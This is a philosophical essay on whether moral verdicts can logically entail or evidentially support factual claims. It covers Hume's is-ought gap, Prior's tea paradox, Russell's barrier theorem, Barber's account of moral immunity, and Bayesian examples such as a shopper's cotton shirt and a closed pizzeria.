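# Can moral judgements settle factual questions? The is-ought gap in reverse

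## Hume's gap and the reverse question

A shopper is about to buy a cheap cotton shirt when a friend says that forced labourers may have picked the cotton. The shopper has bought such shirts for years and feels sure that there is nothing wrong with buying another, so he reasons: "If forced labourers had picked this cotton, it would be wrong to buy the shirt. But it is not wrong to buy the shirt. So forced labourers did not pick the cotton." He has drawn a conclusion about who picked the cotton without investigating where it came from.

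Can a judgement that an act is right, wrong or permissible show what the world is like? This question belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral judgements are and whether they can be true, and to epistemology, the theory of knowledge. It reverses a much better-known question, whether facts about the world can by themselves show what anyone ought to do. Philosophers call the difficulty of getting from facts to duties the is–ought gap, and they have written extensively about it but much less about the reverse question. In *Ought to Is* (2017), the philosophers John Basl and Christian Coons found only two existing answers to their version of the reverse question, both in Alex Barber's *Science's Immunity to Moral Refutation* (2013).

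The shopper's reasoning has three parts. "It is fine to buy the shirt" is a moral verdict, a judgement that a particular act or kind of act is right, wrong, permissible or required. "Prisoners picked this cotton" is a factual claim, which describes the world without making a moral judgement. The "if" sentence is a bridging claim, a premise that links a fact to a moral verdict.

### What Hume noticed

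In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of Book 3 of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that people do not discover right and wrong by reason alone. He gave the example of a wilful murder. Someone who looks for the fact called vice will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no vice until they turn to their own feeling of disapproval. Hume ended the section by observing that other writers begin with "is" and "is not" when they prove that God exists or remark on human affairs, then switch without notice to sentences that all contain "ought" or "ought not". He asked them to explain "how this new relation can be a deduction from others" of a quite different kind, and predicted that attention to this small point would overturn all the common systems of morality.

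On a modest reading, Hume was making a point about logic. In a valid argument the premises entail the conclusion, which means that the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. If no premise contains a moral term, the argument cannot validly deliver a moral conclusion. Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011), defends this reading with some history. Eighteenth-century logicians took it for granted that the content of a conclusion must already lie in the premises, so Hume could expect readers to accept the point without an argument. Nor does it single out morality. As Barber observes, premises that never mention water will not yield a conclusion about water either, trivial cases aside. (Logicians have found cases that are less easy to wave away, and these belong to the formal study of the gap.)

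The argument "prisoners picked this cotton, therefore it is wrong to buy the shirt" is incomplete without a bridging claim, which is itself partly moral. Such a premise is easy to overlook, as in Hume's own argument that the "monkish virtues", such as fasting, celibacy and self-denial, are really vices because they are harmful or disagreeable to the people who have them and to others. In *Laying Down Hume's Law*, Hsueh Qu restores the missing premise, that whatever qualities of mind are harmful and disagreeable in this way are vices, and shows that Hume had stated something close to it just before.

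The modest reading leaves open where bridging claims come from. Pigden illustrates this with the inference from "Fritz is a bachelor" to "Fritz has no wife". The inference holds because of what "bachelor" means. Its logical form is not enough, since an argument of the same form goes from "Obama is a Democrat" to "Obama has no trousers". Adding the definition of "bachelor" as a premise makes the argument logically valid. Perhaps "wrong" can also be defined in factual terms, in which case some bridging claims would be true by definition. Hume's logical point does not rule this out, and on Pigden's account Hume himself defined virtue in terms of what an unbiased spectator would approve of.

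Readers dispute how much more Hume meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, some take Hume to be denying in the paragraph that moral judgements state facts at all, while others take him to mean only that people first acquire the ideas of virtue and vice through feeling. Qu sorts commentators into two camps. One thinks Hume ruled out the step from "is" to "ought". The other, which emerged after a 1959 article by Alasdair MacIntyre, thinks he merely set a challenge and then met it. Qu's own interpretation is stricter than the usual one because it holds that Hume rejected both deductive and probable inferences from facts alone to morals.

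Most of this dispute does not affect the shopper, who argues from a moral judgement to a factual conclusion. The exception is non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements state no facts. If Hume's gap established that view, it would threaten the shopper's argument, because a judgement that cannot be true is a strange premise. Pigden argues convincingly that the gap does not establish it. The principle that a valid argument's conclusion contains only what was already in its premises is enough to explain the gap, and someone who thinks that moral judgements are true or false in the ordinary way can accept that principle.

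### One bridging claim, two directions

Grant the shopper the bridging claim, then, and compare two arguments.

- If prisoners picked this cotton, it is wrong to buy the shirt. Prisoners picked it. So it is wrong to buy the shirt.
- If prisoners picked this cotton, it is wrong to buy the shirt. It is not wrong to buy the shirt. So prisoners did not pick it.

Both arguments are valid, and they share their first premise. The friend would offer the first argument and the shopper the second. Hume's demand for a moral premise gives no reason to prefer either, because the bridging claim meets it in both. The shopper's argument also respects the wider rule about content, because the prisoners and cotton in its conclusion already appear in its first premise.

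The two people face three claims that cannot all be true: the bridging claim, the factual claim that prisoners picked the cotton, and the verdict that buying the shirt is fine. Barber describes scientific disputes in the same way. Marine biologists report that fish have the behaviour and neural structures that go with severe pain in humans. Many people think it is permissible to eat fish. To get a conflict, we must add that causing unnecessary pain is wrong, that the pain is unnecessary if we could live happily without eating the animal, and that we could live happily without fish. Unless the conflict is only apparent because a word has shifted its meaning, logic requires us to reject the finding, the verdict or one of the added assumptions, but it does not determine which.

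Gilbert Harman (1984) pointed out that rules of logic hold without exception, but no rule of the same form governs what to believe. Somebody who believes p, and believes that if p then q, may do better to drop one of those beliefs than to accept q, for instance when q is absurd. The validity of the two arguments is therefore not enough to determine whether the shopper should dismiss the friend's remark or reconsider the purchase.

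Two familiar complaints fail to refute the shopper's argument. Hume made one of them in *The same subject continu'd*, an earlier part of the *Treatise*, where he wrote that "there is no method of reasoning more common, and yet none more blameable" than trying to refute a hypothesis by its dangerous consequences for religion and morality. He thought that an opinion that leads to absurdities is certainly false, but that a dangerous opinion may be true. The shopper, however, argues that the prisoners' existence is inconsistent with something true, not that believing in them would be dangerous or upsetting. This is closer to the refutation by absurdity that Hume allowed.

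The other complaint is that the inference commits the moralistic fallacy, which a popular definition quoted at downes.ca describes as the leap from how things should be to how they are. For example, someone commits it by concluding that nobody works under compulsion because nobody ought to. The shopper's inference may be bad for another reason, but it does not commit this fallacy, because the verdict is about the act of buying and a stated premise connects that act with the cotton field.

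### Entailment, evidence and a reason to look harder

A moral judgement might bear on a factual question in several ways, and people who argue about whether "ought" can support "is" often have different ones in mind.

A moral judgement might entail an answer to a factual question. The shopper's verdict does so when combined with the bridging claim. Basl and Coons give a shorter example. If "ought" implies "can", then "we ought to reduce net suffering" entails "we can reduce net suffering". They add that it still seems illegitimate to draw this conclusion. Nobody finds out what human beings are able to do by first settling what they ought to do. Premises can entail a conclusion even if nobody has grounds for believing them.

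A moral judgement might instead be evidence for a factual claim, making it more probable without entailing it. Wet pavements are evidence of rain, although a street-cleaning lorry would also leave them wet. Philosophers dispute whether moral judgements are evidence in this sense, and Barber starts by observing that in science they seem not to be. We would think it odd if a reviewer of the fish studies listed the permissibility of eating fish as evidence alongside the neurological and behavioural results. Barber calls this apparent exemption of scientific findings from moral counter-evidence "moral immunity".

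Barber also allows moral convictions a more modest role. A clash with a moral conviction may reasonably motivate people to look for flaws in the fish studies, even if it is no sign that the flaws exist. It changes what they do next without changing their confidence in the findings. If they discover a contaminated sample, the evidence of a flaw is the sample rather than the clash that led them to look.

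Re-examining a study is harder to separate from doubting it than it seems. One reason to re-examine a study is that a mistake would do serious harm, as when a false report of forced labour would ruin an honest farmer. This gives no reason to expect an error. Another reason is that we expect to find an error, which already means doubting the result to some degree. Barber's remarks on racist science are of this second kind. If a study appears to license racism, we have reason to suspect its methods, because there is a long record of shoddy work with a racist agenda. This suspicion lowers the study's standing, but it rests on the historical record, and somebody with no moral views could draw the same conclusion from that record.

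### Credence and Bayes' rule

Credences can make "more probable than before" exact. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The textbook chapter *Epistemology, Probability, and Science*, from the Rebus Community, uses the claim that the number of people now alive is odd as an example of credence 0.5.

Suppose the shopper has credence 0.95 in the bridging claim and 0.9 in the verdict. The chance that at least one of them is false is then at most 0.05 + 0.1, or 0.15, so a consistent shopper must have credence of at least 0.85 that prisoners did not pick the cotton. Now the friend produces a shipping record, and the shopper's credence that prisoners did pick it rises to 0.8. The probabilities that each premise is false must then add up to at least 0.8, so if the bridging claim stays at 0.95, the verdict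 has to fall to 0.25 or lower. The arithmetic rules out some combinations of credences, but it does not show whether the shipping record should have changed the shopper's credence that much.

For that we need a rule for responding to evidence. The usual one is Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so that a credence of 0.75 makes odds of 3 to 1. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. The rule is:

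posterior odds of H = prior odds of H × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of H before E is taken into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of E if H is true, divided by the probability of E if H is false. E is evidence for H when the ratio is greater than 1 and against H when it is less than 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, E has no bearing on H, however vivid or important E may be.

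The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example from American mortality figures. Of about 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, some 2.4 million died during the year, so the odds that a randomly chosen person died are 2.4 to 272.6, or about 1 to 114. Of those who died, 57 per cent were 75 or older, compared with about 5.6 per cent of those who survived. The likelihood ratio is therefore a little over 10, and learning that the person was 75 or older raises the odds of death to about 1 to 11, a probability of 0.082. The evidence is strong, in that it multiplies the odds by ten, but the person still probably survived. A moral verdict could likewise be real evidence for a factual claim and still leave the claim improbable.

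The rule creates a difficulty because it implies that whenever E supports H, H also supports E. E raises the probability of H exactly when the probability of both together is greater than the probability of H multiplied by the probability of E, and this condition stays the same when E and H are swapped. If paid workers picked the cotton, buying the shirt is surely more likely to be permissible. By the rule, if buying the shirt is permissible, paid workers are more likely to have picked the cotton. Yet Barber holds that scientific claims can count as evidence about morals, while moral claims as such do not count as evidence about science.

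Probability theory does not produce that asymmetry, so if the asymmetry is real, the obvious place to look for its source is how people reach their verdicts. A birth certificate can establish that someone was over 75 before anyone asks whether that person died. The shopper had no such independent evidence that the shirt was fine to buy, and felt sure of it largely because it had never seemed likely that prisoners picked the cotton.

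## How moral claims can logically imply factual ones

The shopper needed a bridging claim to get from a verdict about a shirt to a conclusion about cotton. Some moral claims imply facts without a premise like that. "He was wrong to lie", for instance, implies that he lied. So we can't simply reverse "no ought from is" into "no is from ought", and there are at least four kinds of valid argument from moral claims to factual ones.

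### What "ought" implies about ability

Suppose that Sally is drowning and a bystander judges, "I must save Sally." According to a widely accepted principle, "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody is obligated to do what they cannot do. Basl and Coons observe that if this principle is true, the bystander's judgement arguably entails that the bystander is physically and psychologically able to save her.

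Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends the principle that "ought" implies "can" as a truth about the concept of obligation. He argues that obligations correspond to reasons for action, reasons for action to potential actions, and potential actions to ability plus opportunity. A strong swimmer who is stuck in a locked car on the riverbank has the ability to save Sally but not the opportunity, and so has no obligation to save her.

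The inference from "ought" to "can" works only for some uses of "ought". *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (Bradley 2024) argues that the principle that "ought" implies "can" is true when "ought" concerns what to do, but false when it concerns what would be ideal. We can agree that nobody ought to die of malaria this year without believing that anyone can prevent every death. The paper concludes that philosophers cannot in general appeal to the principle. Conditional obligations are another exception. In an example from *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey* (Vranas 2018), you have an obligation to vaccinate someone tomorrow only if you synthesise a vaccine today. It does not follow that you can vaccinate anyone tomorrow, since you may be unable to make the vaccine.

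Vranas (2024), in *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can*, also distinguishes what is obligatory for somebody from what is obligatory without being obligatory for anyone in particular. Suppose you and I have each promised to win a gold medal in the same race. Each of us can win, and we could both win by tying for first place, but nobody can bring about a tie. According to Vranas, it is obligatory that we both win, because morality requires that both promises be kept, but this is not obligatory for anyone in particular. We therefore cannot infer from this kind of "ought" that anyone can bring about what is obligatory.

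We can still infer that the matter is open. Vranas argues that whatever is obligatory at a given time is "historically contingent" at that time, meaning that the history of the world so far settles it neither as true nor as false. He first argues that nothing already settled as false is obligatory. If something is obligatory now, it is also obligatory given everything that has already happened. The obligatory thing and the history are then obligatory together, given the history. Since a logical impossibility cannot be obligatory, the obligatory thing must be compatible with the history. For example, a borrower who misses the first of ten monthly instalments on Monday no longer has an obligation on Tuesday to pay all ten on time, though the other nine are still due. A parallel argument about what is forbidden shows that nothing already settled as true is obligatory. So if it is still obligatory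 that you call me by two o'clock, we can infer a modest fact about the past, that you have not called yet.

### Bridging claims on a larger scale

Philosophers have also used the shopper's form of argument, a bridging claim plus the denial of its moral part, on much larger questions than the one about cotton. Vacchablogga's *Deriving an 'is' from an 'ought'* (2024), a critical blog post, collects several examples. One is Mark Heller's argument against modal realism, the view that every possible world exists just as ours does. If modal realism is true, the same total amount of good and bad exists whatever we do, so morality never requires us to save drowning children. But it sometimes does, so modal realism is false. Vacchablogga points out that the bridging claim in such an argument is itself normative, so a descriptive conclusion follows from purely normative premises.

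Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Elzein's *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* discusses Ishtiyaque Haji's argument that determinism threatens obligation itself, because "ought" implies both "can" and "able not to". Someone who is certain that people have obligations could use the same premises about "ought" to conclude that determinism is false. Elzein sees little reason to accept that "ought" implies "able not to". Vranas avoids the issue by leaving the laws of nature out of the history of the world. If that history included the laws, and the past and the laws together guaranteed that one person would kill another tomorrow, it would not be obligatory to refrain.

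### Deeds and thick words

A moral judgement about a past act usually implies that the act happened. "He was wrong to lie" implies that he lied, and in ordinary conversation so does "He was not wrong to lie". Someone who thinks he told the truth therefore has to reject both statements. "It would be wrong for him to lie" does not imply that he lied.

Other factual implications come from the meanings of moral words. "Cruel" both condemns an act and describes it, while "wrong" conveys almost nothing about what the act was like. If an overseer was cruel to the cotton pickers, the overseer caused them suffering or was at least willing to. If a labour scheme is oppressive, some people have power over others and use it to burden them. Philosophers call words like "cruel" and "oppressive" thick, and words like "wrong" and "good" thin. They disagree about whether we can separate a thick word into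 a neutral description and a condemnation. The factual implication holds on either view, because nobody can be cruel while being wholly unwilling to cause or tolerate suffering.

Denials of moral claims imply less about the facts. "The overseer was not cruel" may be true because nobody suffered, or because the overseer did everything possible to prevent the suffering. An official who is sure that a labour scheme is not oppressive cannot infer from this alone what happens in the fields.

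### From a moral difference to a factual one

Most moral philosophers accept that the moral supervenes on the factual, meaning that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some fact. Suppose a shopper judges that it is fine to buy a blue shirt and wrong to buy a grey one. If he is right, the two purchases must differ in some fact, but the judgements alone don't show which. Prisoners may have picked the cotton for the grey shirt, or the shopper may have promised his sister that he would leave it for her.

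Any two purchases differ in countless ways, so the shopper learns little by concluding that these two do. To learn more from the verdicts, he has to rule out the other differences that could matter. If he knows that the purchases are alike in every morally relevant respect except perhaps who picked the cotton, he can infer that the pickers' circumstances differed. He still needs a bridging claim to work out which shirt contains the prisoners' cotton.

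Pigden (2025), reviewing Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, argues that Hume's gap is compatible with supervenience, which means that the facts somehow fix the moral truths. On this view, a statement linking certain facts to a certain moral truth is not a truth of logic, even if it is necessarily true. Likewise, the shopper's inference from a moral difference to a factual one depends on supervenience and does not follow by logic alone.

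### Prior's "or"

Hume's gap is itself harder to state than it looks. In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior produced a pair of arguments that seem to cross it by logic alone. The first runs:

- People in England commonly drink tea.
- So either people in England commonly drink tea, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

The second uses the same "or" sentence as a premise:

- People in England do not commonly drink tea.
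- Either people in England commonly drink tea, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Both arguments are valid, and one of them must get a moral conclusion from factual premises. If the "or" sentence is moral, the first argument does this. If it is not moral, the second does.

Pigden's repair is based on whether an argument's validity depends on its moral words. In the first argument, we could replace "all New Zealanders ought to be shot" with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs" and the argument would remain valid. In the second, the moral clause links the premise to the conclusion, so the "or" sentence counts as moral when it serves as a premise.

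*Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap* (Maitzen 1998) describes and attacks Toomas Karmo's repair, which makes whether a sentence is ethical depend on the facts. Karmo counts a sentence as ethical if, with the facts held fixed, it is true on one ethical standard and false on another. Suppose that true premises entail an ethical conclusion. Some alternative standard makes the conclusion false, so it must also make at least one premise false, and that premise is therefore ethical too. So no valid argument with true, non-ethical premises has an ethical conclusion. Because the English do drink tea, Prior's "or" sentence is true on every ethical standard and so is not ethical, and his second argument has a false first premise.

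Gillian Russell offers a more general result in *How to Prove Hume's Law*. In Russell's logic, a model contains a set of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world, and a non-empty group of "superb" worlds. "It ought to be that p" is true if p holds in every superb world. A sentence is normative if, in some model where it is true, we could make it false just by choosing a different group of superb worlds. Russell proves that non-normative premises never entail a normative conclusion unless the premises already guarantee that no change in the superb worlds could make the conclusion false. Without such a guarantee, there is some model in which the premises are true and a change of superb worlds makes the conclusion false. The premises stay true after the change because they are non-normative, so the argument is invalid.

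Prior's first argument falls under the exception because, if the English drink tea, no change of moral standard can make the "or" sentence false. The premises of his second argument are normative when taken together. The exception also covers an example from George Mavrodes, who used the contrapositive of "ought implies can" to draw a normative conclusion from a factual premise. If the bystander cannot save Sally, it is not the case that the bystander ought to. In Russell's models, if no possible world contains the rescue, no superb world contains it either.

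Russell finds the same pattern elsewhere, which suggests that the exception is not ad hoc. Someone who knows every fact stated without "I" or "here" generally cannot deduce who or where they are, although "everything is physical" does entail "I am physical". In *Barriers to entailment* (2023), Russell argues that the case for Hume's law is as strong as the case for familiar barriers, such as the one between claims about the past and claims about the future.

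Maitzen rejects the whole enterprise and offers this argument:

- Some ethical claims are true.
- Either no ethical claim is true, or torturing babies just for fun is wrong.
- So torturing babies just for fun is wrong.

Maitzen's argument is valid and its conclusion is moral. Maitzen contends that neither premise is moral. Even a moral nihilist, who thinks that no ethical claim is true, can accept the second one. Pigden and Gerhard Schurz, another defender of the gap, classify a premise partly by its role in the argument, and in *Reply to Critics* Maitzen accuses them of begging the question. This objection has some force against their way of classifying premises, but less against Russell's test, which applies to the premises as a set and depends only on whether a change of moral standard could make them false. If we change the standard so that it permits the torture but leave some ethical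 claims true, Maitzen's second premise becomes false. The pair is therefore normative by Russell's test, however we classify each premise alone.

### Whether the repairs block the reverse direction

None of these repairs blocks the inference from moral claims to facts. Karmo and Russell both rely on changing the moral standard while keeping the facts fixed. This can show that an argument for a moral conclusion is invalid, but it cannot make a factual conclusion false. Russell designed the logic so that "you ought to save her" entails "it is possible that you save her".

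Pigden's principle applies in both directions, since it bars a conclusion from containing a new non-logical word unless any other word of the same grammatical type could replace it without making the argument invalid. But moral claims contain many factual words. The principle would bar an inference from "lying is wrong" to a conclusion about hedgehogs, but it doesn't bar the shopper's argument. It does mean that Pigden has to treat "ought implies can" as an extra premise rather than a rule of logic.

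Prior's second argument also works with its moral and factual parts exchanged. The shopper's bridging claim, "if prisoners picked this cotton, it is wrong to buy the shirt", can be rewritten as "either prisoners did not pick this cotton, or it is wrong to buy the shirt". Together with the claim that it is not wrong to buy the shirt, this implies that prisoners did not pick the cotton.

A modest barrier remains in Russell's models, where a bare "ought" claim has consequences for what is possible but not for what actually happens. Given any model in which nobody ought to force prisoners to pick cotton, we can add a world in which somebody does force them, leave it out of the superb group, and make it the actual world. The "ought" claim is still true. To draw a conclusion about what happens in the cotton field, the shopper therefore needs a premise about that field.

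### The gentle murder

One argument of the shopper's form has a conclusion that nobody would accept on these grounds. It comes from a puzzle that James Forrester published in 1984, and in one version it runs:

- If Jones kills Smith, he ought to kill him gently.
- It is not the case that Jones ought to kill Smith gently, because he ought not to kill him at all.
- So Jones will not kill Smith.

Both premises seem true, but they do not protect Smith. This form of argument, from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p", is usually called modus tollens and is among the most familiar in logic.

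A common diagnosis, which Vacchablogga thinks is probably right, is that the first premise is ambiguous in scope. "Ought" may apply only to the second half, so that if Jones kills Smith, he has a duty to kill him gently. Or it may apply to the whole sentence, so that it ought to be the case that if Jones kills Smith, he does so gently. On the second reading, the other premise does not negate the "then" part of a conditional, so the argument is not modus tollens. But if nobody kills anybody in the morally best worlds, it is trivially true in all of them that if Jones kills Smith, he does so gently, and also that if he kills Smith, he does so brutally. A better version compares the worlds in which Jones does kill Smith and ranks those where he does so gently as less bad.

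Yalcin (2012), in *A Counterexample to Modus Tollens*, mentions the gentle murder only in passing and bases the main case on an urn of 100 marbles. Ten are big and blue, 30 big and red, 50 small and blue, and 10 small and red. Someone draws a marble at random and hides it under a cup. If the marble is big, it is likely red, since 30 of the 40 big marbles are red. The marble is not likely red, since only 40 of the 100 are. These two claims do not imply that the marble is not big. Yalcin concludes that modus tollens is not valid in general, although it holds when the conditional contains no word like "likely" or "ought".

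Yalcin argues that scope cannot also explain the marbles example. He uses a sentence in which "probably" covers only one of two guests: if Sally has come to the party, Isaac has come too and Steve probably has. Given that Sally is there, it follows that Isaac is there. If "probably" applied to the whole sentence, it would follow only that Isaac is probably there. So "probably" can apply to just part of the "then" clause. "Ought" seems to behave the same way in "If Jones kills Smith, Smith's children will be orphans and Jones ought to support them." That shows only that the narrow reading is available, and a defender of the scope diagnosis can still say that the gentle murder premise is true only on the wide one. Charlow notes in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning* that critics have also challenged Yalcin's marbles example for neglecting how "likely" depends on context.

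The marble example is relevant to the shopper's argument whichever side is right about modus tollens, because "wrong", like "likely", can depend on what information is available. Perhaps buying the shirt is fine given what the shopper knows, but would be wrong if prisoners had picked the cotton. Both claims can be true when prisoners did pick it and he doesn't know. His argument is valid only if "wrong" means the same thing in both premises, for instance wrong in light of all the facts. But with that meaning, his premise that the purchase is not wrong is a much stronger claim.

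### What a valid argument establishes

If the shopper does mean this, his argument is valid. Two general moral principles can entail a factual claim in the same way. Basl and Coons argue that calling such inferences invalid would be a mistake, because their validity is what puts pressure on people to revise a premise when they have no reason to accept the conclusion.

The bystander on the riverbank is in the same position. If "I must save Sally" entails "I can save Sally", the bystander cannot consistently accept the first claim and reject the second. But Basl and Coons point out that the moral judgement gives the bystander no reason to believe that he or she can reach Sally in time. The bystander already assumed that in judging that there was a duty to save her, and has learned nothing new about the distance or the current.

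## Why a verdict built on factual assumptions cannot test them

The bystander on the riverbank learned nothing about the current by judging that there was a duty to save Sally. Barber thinks that moral convictions are just as uninformative when they conflict with scientific findings. His clearest example is the conflict over fish, which Basl and Coons turn into an argument of the shopper's form:

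- It is morally permissible for me to eat fish.
- If eating fish caused them severe and avoidable pain, it would not be permissible.
- So my eating fish does not cause them severe and avoidable pain.

The argument is valid, and many people who eat fish would accept both premises, but it would be absurd to offer it as a reply to the marine biologists. Barber means that the moral conviction counts for nothing against the studies of fish brains and behaviour, not just that the studies outweigh it.

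Barber's claim covers moral convictions themselves, not every belief that comes with a moral opinion. Some psychologists doubt that people have stable traits, such as honesty, that show in every situation. Suppose someone has a hunch that certain people never knowingly mislead anyone, but has no view on whether this is admirable. Hunches are often weak evidence, so this one counts slightly against the psychologists' view. If someone else has the same hunch and also admires such people, the admiration adds no further evidence, according to Barber.

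Good historical evidence can also be stated in moral words. Barber imagines finding credible evidence that a regime was oppressive in 4500 BCE, but no records showing whether it lasted another century. Oppression can bring regimes down, so this is some evidence that it did not last. But we can put the same evidence in non-moral terms: the regime's subjects thought it oppressive, and people who think this tend to resist. A historian with no opinion about whether the regime really was unjust could still use it. We can't restate the fish argument this way, because it offers no evidence without the verdict that eating fish is permissible.

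### Three explanations that fail

Philosophers who deny that moral judgements are objectively true can readily explain moral immunity. Barber is more interested in how everyone else could explain it, and he rejects several answers before giving his own.

The finding about fish and the moral conviction conflict once we add the bridging claim about avoidable pain. This holds even if no finding about fish implies, by itself, anything about what we ought to do, so Hume's gap doesn't show that the two never conflicted.

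Barber argues against treating moral judgements as evidence about the world, even as much weaker evidence than observation. If they were weak evidence, then when the data supported two theories equally well, a moral judgement consistent with only one of them should make us favour that one. Physicists, for example, have struggled to find data that separate the "many-worlds" view, on which our universe is one of many equally real ones, from its rivals. Barber thinks that a moral judgement, however secure, would not help us choose between such theories. Moral evidence would have to be vanishingly weak to explain this, and then we could hardly claim to have moral knowledge at all.

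Several people offered Barber a counterexample. Suppose the data slightly favour some theory, and an infallible oracle tells us that if the theory is true, it is permissible to torture irritating neighbours. Many of us would become less confident of the theory. Barber replies that we are probably imagining an oracle who also tells us that such torture is wrong. If the oracle is an expert only on what theories imply, and has no opinion about torture, he thinks we would re-examine our moral views rather than doubt the theory. This is his least convincing reply. The permissibility of eating fish plainly rests on assumptions about fish, but the wrongness of torturing people for being irritating does not seem to rest on any assumption about physics, so we should not expect to treat the two judgements alike.

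Supervenience does not explain moral immunity either. Two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some fact, but moral judgements could still be evidence about the facts. The mental supervenes on the physical too, and we treat a sharp pain as evidence that certain nerve fibres are firing. Basl and Coons add that we often learn about a thing from something that depends on it. Whether a magnet will pick up a key depends on what the key is made of, so we can use a magnet to find out whether the key contains iron.

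### The closed pizzeria

Barber's own explanation starts with a non-moral case. You want pizza, believe there is a pizzeria in the nearest town, and conclude that a trip there is sensible. Then you faintly recall someone telling you that the pizzeria has closed. It would be perverse to reason that whoever told you must have been wrong, because the trip is sensible and would not be if the pizzeria had closed. Barber thinks the good sense of the trip is no evidence at all against the recollection.

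Your verdict on the trip lacks independent support. The recollection gives you some grounds for thinking that the pizzeria has closed, and you have grounds for the general rules of sensible planning. But your only ground for thinking that this trip is sensible is that this conclusion follows from those rules and the assumption that the pizzeria is open, so using the verdict to defend that assumption is circular.

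We can see the mistake by using credences. Suppose you began with even odds that the pizzeria was open, and then found it in a guidebook. If the guidebook is nine times as likely to list the pizzeria if it is open as if it is not, your odds rose to 9 to 1, a credence of 0.9. If you have no other doubts about the trip, your credence that it is sensible is also 0.9. Then you have the recollection, which is, say, six times as likely if the pizzeria has closed as if it is open. Your odds that it is open fall to 9 to 6, a credence of 0.6, and your credence that the trip is sensible falls with them.

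Suppose you then treat the verdict as further evidence, as strong as the guidebook. You multiply the odds by nine again and get 13.5 to 1, a credence of about 0.93. You are now more confident that the pizzeria is open than you were before you remembered hearing that it had closed. You have counted the guidebook twice, once directly and once through the verdict you based on it.

This also explains the puzzle about Bayes' rule, under which evidence runs in both directions. If the trip is sensible, the pizzeria must be open, so learning independently that the trip is sensible would give you excellent evidence about the pizzeria. But you have only judged that the trip is sensible, and given the guidebook entry, you would have made the same judgement whether or not the pizzeria had closed, so your judgement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

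Barber thinks that the fish argument fails in the same way. People who judge that eating fish is permissible because they believe fish feel little pain cannot use that verdict to show that fish feel little pain. Others may think that animals do not matter morally, in which case their verdict does not depend on what fish feel. But then they have no reason to accept the bridging claim that severe and avoidable pain would make eating fish wrong. Vacchablogga presents this as a general dilemma for arguments of the shopper's form. If the verdict depends on the disputed fact, we cannot defend the verdict without first taking a side on the fact, and if it does not, we cannot defend the bridging claim.

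### Principles and the verdicts derived from them

Barber divides moral judgements into two classes to cover every conflict between morality and science. He calls them "M-class" and "m-class", but "principles" and "derived verdicts" are easier to tell apart. Principles include the judgements that pain is bad, that breaking promises is wrong, and that "ought" implies "can". We know them without observation, if we know them at all, and observation adds nothing to their support. Derived verdicts include the judgements that I may eat fish and that I ought to phone my brother. Their only support comes from principles combined with factual assumptions, such as that I promised my brother I would phone.

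Barber uses himself as an example. He was born in the United Kingdom, so the Constitution bars him from being President of the United States, and since nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, he has no duty to run. Suppose evidence emerges that he was born in Oregon and is in every other way the ideal candidate. He could not reply that he has no duty to run and so cannot have been born in Oregon, because that verdict depends on his having been born in Britain. Nor could he appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can", because it conflicts with a claim about his birthplace only when combined with the verdict.

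On this account, even a true and well-supported moral judgement is never evidence for or against a scientific finding. Any moral argument against a finding needs a verdict derived from factual assumptions, and the finding contradicts one of those assumptions.

Barber admits that this explanation creates a problem for moral philosophers, who often test principles against cases, much as scientists test theories against observations. Robert Nozick, for example, tested the view that only experiences matter by asking whether we would plug into a machine that could give us any experiences we liked. He warned that the test works only if we judge the example on its own, without applying the view being tested. But if judgements about particular cases have no support apart from principles, they cannot test principles. Barber concludes that people who believe in objective moral truths must either accept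 that moral support runs only from principles down to cases or find another explanation of moral immunity.

Basl and Coons consider this account of moral knowledge intolerably restrictive. They also doubt that we can tell which judgements belong to which class. On Kant's theory, "lying is wrong" may be a principle we can know without observation. On rule utilitarianism, which judges acts by the rules that would have the best consequences if people followed them, its truth presumably depends on what happens when people lie. Until we know which theory is right, we cannot check whether every suspicious inference uses a derived verdict. Basl and Coons think some of these inferences use none, because two general principles can together imply something about the world.

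Their complaint about restrictiveness is a good one. The argument about the pizzeria fails because of how you arrived at one particular verdict. We can say this without claiming that everybody deduces every verdict about a particular case from principles, which is not how moral judgement usually feels.

### The bomb under the bed

Basl and Coons try to explain the circularity without Barber's account of moral knowledge. In their main example, which they call Bed Bomb, a father who has overslept wakes to the sound of young, hungry and unattended children. It seems obvious to him that he should get up. But he is fond of research, and he reasons as follows:

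- I should get out of bed.
- If there were a weight-sensitive bomb under my bed, it would not be true that I should get out of bed.
- So there is no weight-sensitive bomb under my bed.

Reassured by this discovery, he falls asleep again.

The father may have inferred from a principle that he should get up. Suppose he promised to feed the children by ten. He would then reason that people in circumstances like his should keep their promises, and that in his circumstances, getting up is the way to keep this one. He needs "in circumstances like his" because he knows there are exceptions, and one of them is a bomb that would go off when he stood up.

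The problem with his argument depends on what he counts as his circumstances. If they include or imply the absence of a bomb, he assumed his conclusion at the start, and the promise and the children do not help him reach it. If they leave open whether there is a bomb, his principle also covers mornings with a bomb under the bed, and it implies that he should keep his promise on those mornings too. This contradicts his own view that he should stay in bed if there is a bomb, so at least one of his premises is false.

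A more cautious father could avoid the contradiction by saying that people in such circumstances should nearly always keep their promises, but this would not help him show that there is no bomb. He accepts that he should not get up if there is one, so to be consistent he cannot be more confident that he should get up than that there is no bomb. To have credence 0.99 that he should get up, he must have credence of at least 0.99 that there is no bomb, and his promise and the time of day have no bearing on whether there is one.

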